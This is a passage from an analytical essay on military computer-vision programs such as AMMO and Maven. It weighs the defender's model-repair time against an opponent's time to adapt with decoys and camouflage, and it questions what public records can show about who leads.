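Public exercises have not always been a hard test of machine vision. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at an army base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The choice of target was sensible, since the aim was to practise passing a detection on to the people who strike. But finding it counted as a success, whereas in a war the algorithm should reject a decoy like this.

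Retraining may not help against a good decoy. If a real tank and a copy look the same to a satellite, as in the models of decoys, a classifier can't learn to tell them apart from any number of labelled images. The defender then needs another kind of sensor, and her repair time is the time it takes to buy and install it. Domino credits much of AMMO's speed to separating software updates from hardware updates, but this doesn't help when the hardware must change. Retraining is more likely to help against paint or netting that leaves some trace in the image.

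CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* retells a July 2022 news story about two software engineers attached to an army unit at war. They built a vision program to find camouflaged targets and kept revising it with the soldiers who used it. This arrangement removes most of the steps between noticing a failure and fielding a fix, because soldiers can report mistakes directly to the engineers. The story is a single secondhand anecdote, and an army may struggle to provide two engineers for every unit.

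Pierson cites the war in Ukraine as proof that computer vision and commercial imagery can work at scale, since together they tracked Russian troop movements and damage to infrastructure in public view. But tracking large movements from above is a different task from recognising one vehicle under a net, so this success gives little indication of how long a vision model on a drone will work before the other side learns to evade it.

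### The opponent's clock

All the figures so far concern the defender's repair time. The opponent's adaptation time is much harder to learn, because it starts when the defender fields a new model, which she doesn't announce, and ends when the opponent finds a way to beat it, which he has every reason to hide.

A defender can date a model's failure only from when she notices it, so her records overstate how long the model works. Suppose the opponent adapts in 14 days and the repair takes 42, including the 10 days she needs to notice the failure. Her records will show a model that worked for 24 days and a repair that took 32. She will conclude that the model fails 57% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

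A classifier can also fail without any action by the opponent. If Maven recognises fewer vehicles after moving from a desert to a forest, the opponent may have changed nothing, but the records would look the same if he had found a good disguise. An opponent who is holding back his best method of evasion has already adapted, but the defender's data does not show it.

A model that takes six months to update would fail most of the time against any opponent who adapts in less than six months. If AMMO's updates now take one to two weeks, the model would fail that often only against opponents who adapt faster than that. The Navy can therefore keep up with a much wider range of opponents, provided the project's own figures are right and the repairs work. How many real opponents fall within that range is unknown, so the public record cannot establish who leads.

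Better numbers probably exist. According to Stone, the AMMO software lets the Navy monitor how its models perform in the field and identify failures, so its logs should show when each drop in performance occurred and when it was repaired. Calculating the opponent's term in the formula would require matching those dates with the opponent's records, which usually become available only after a war, if at all.
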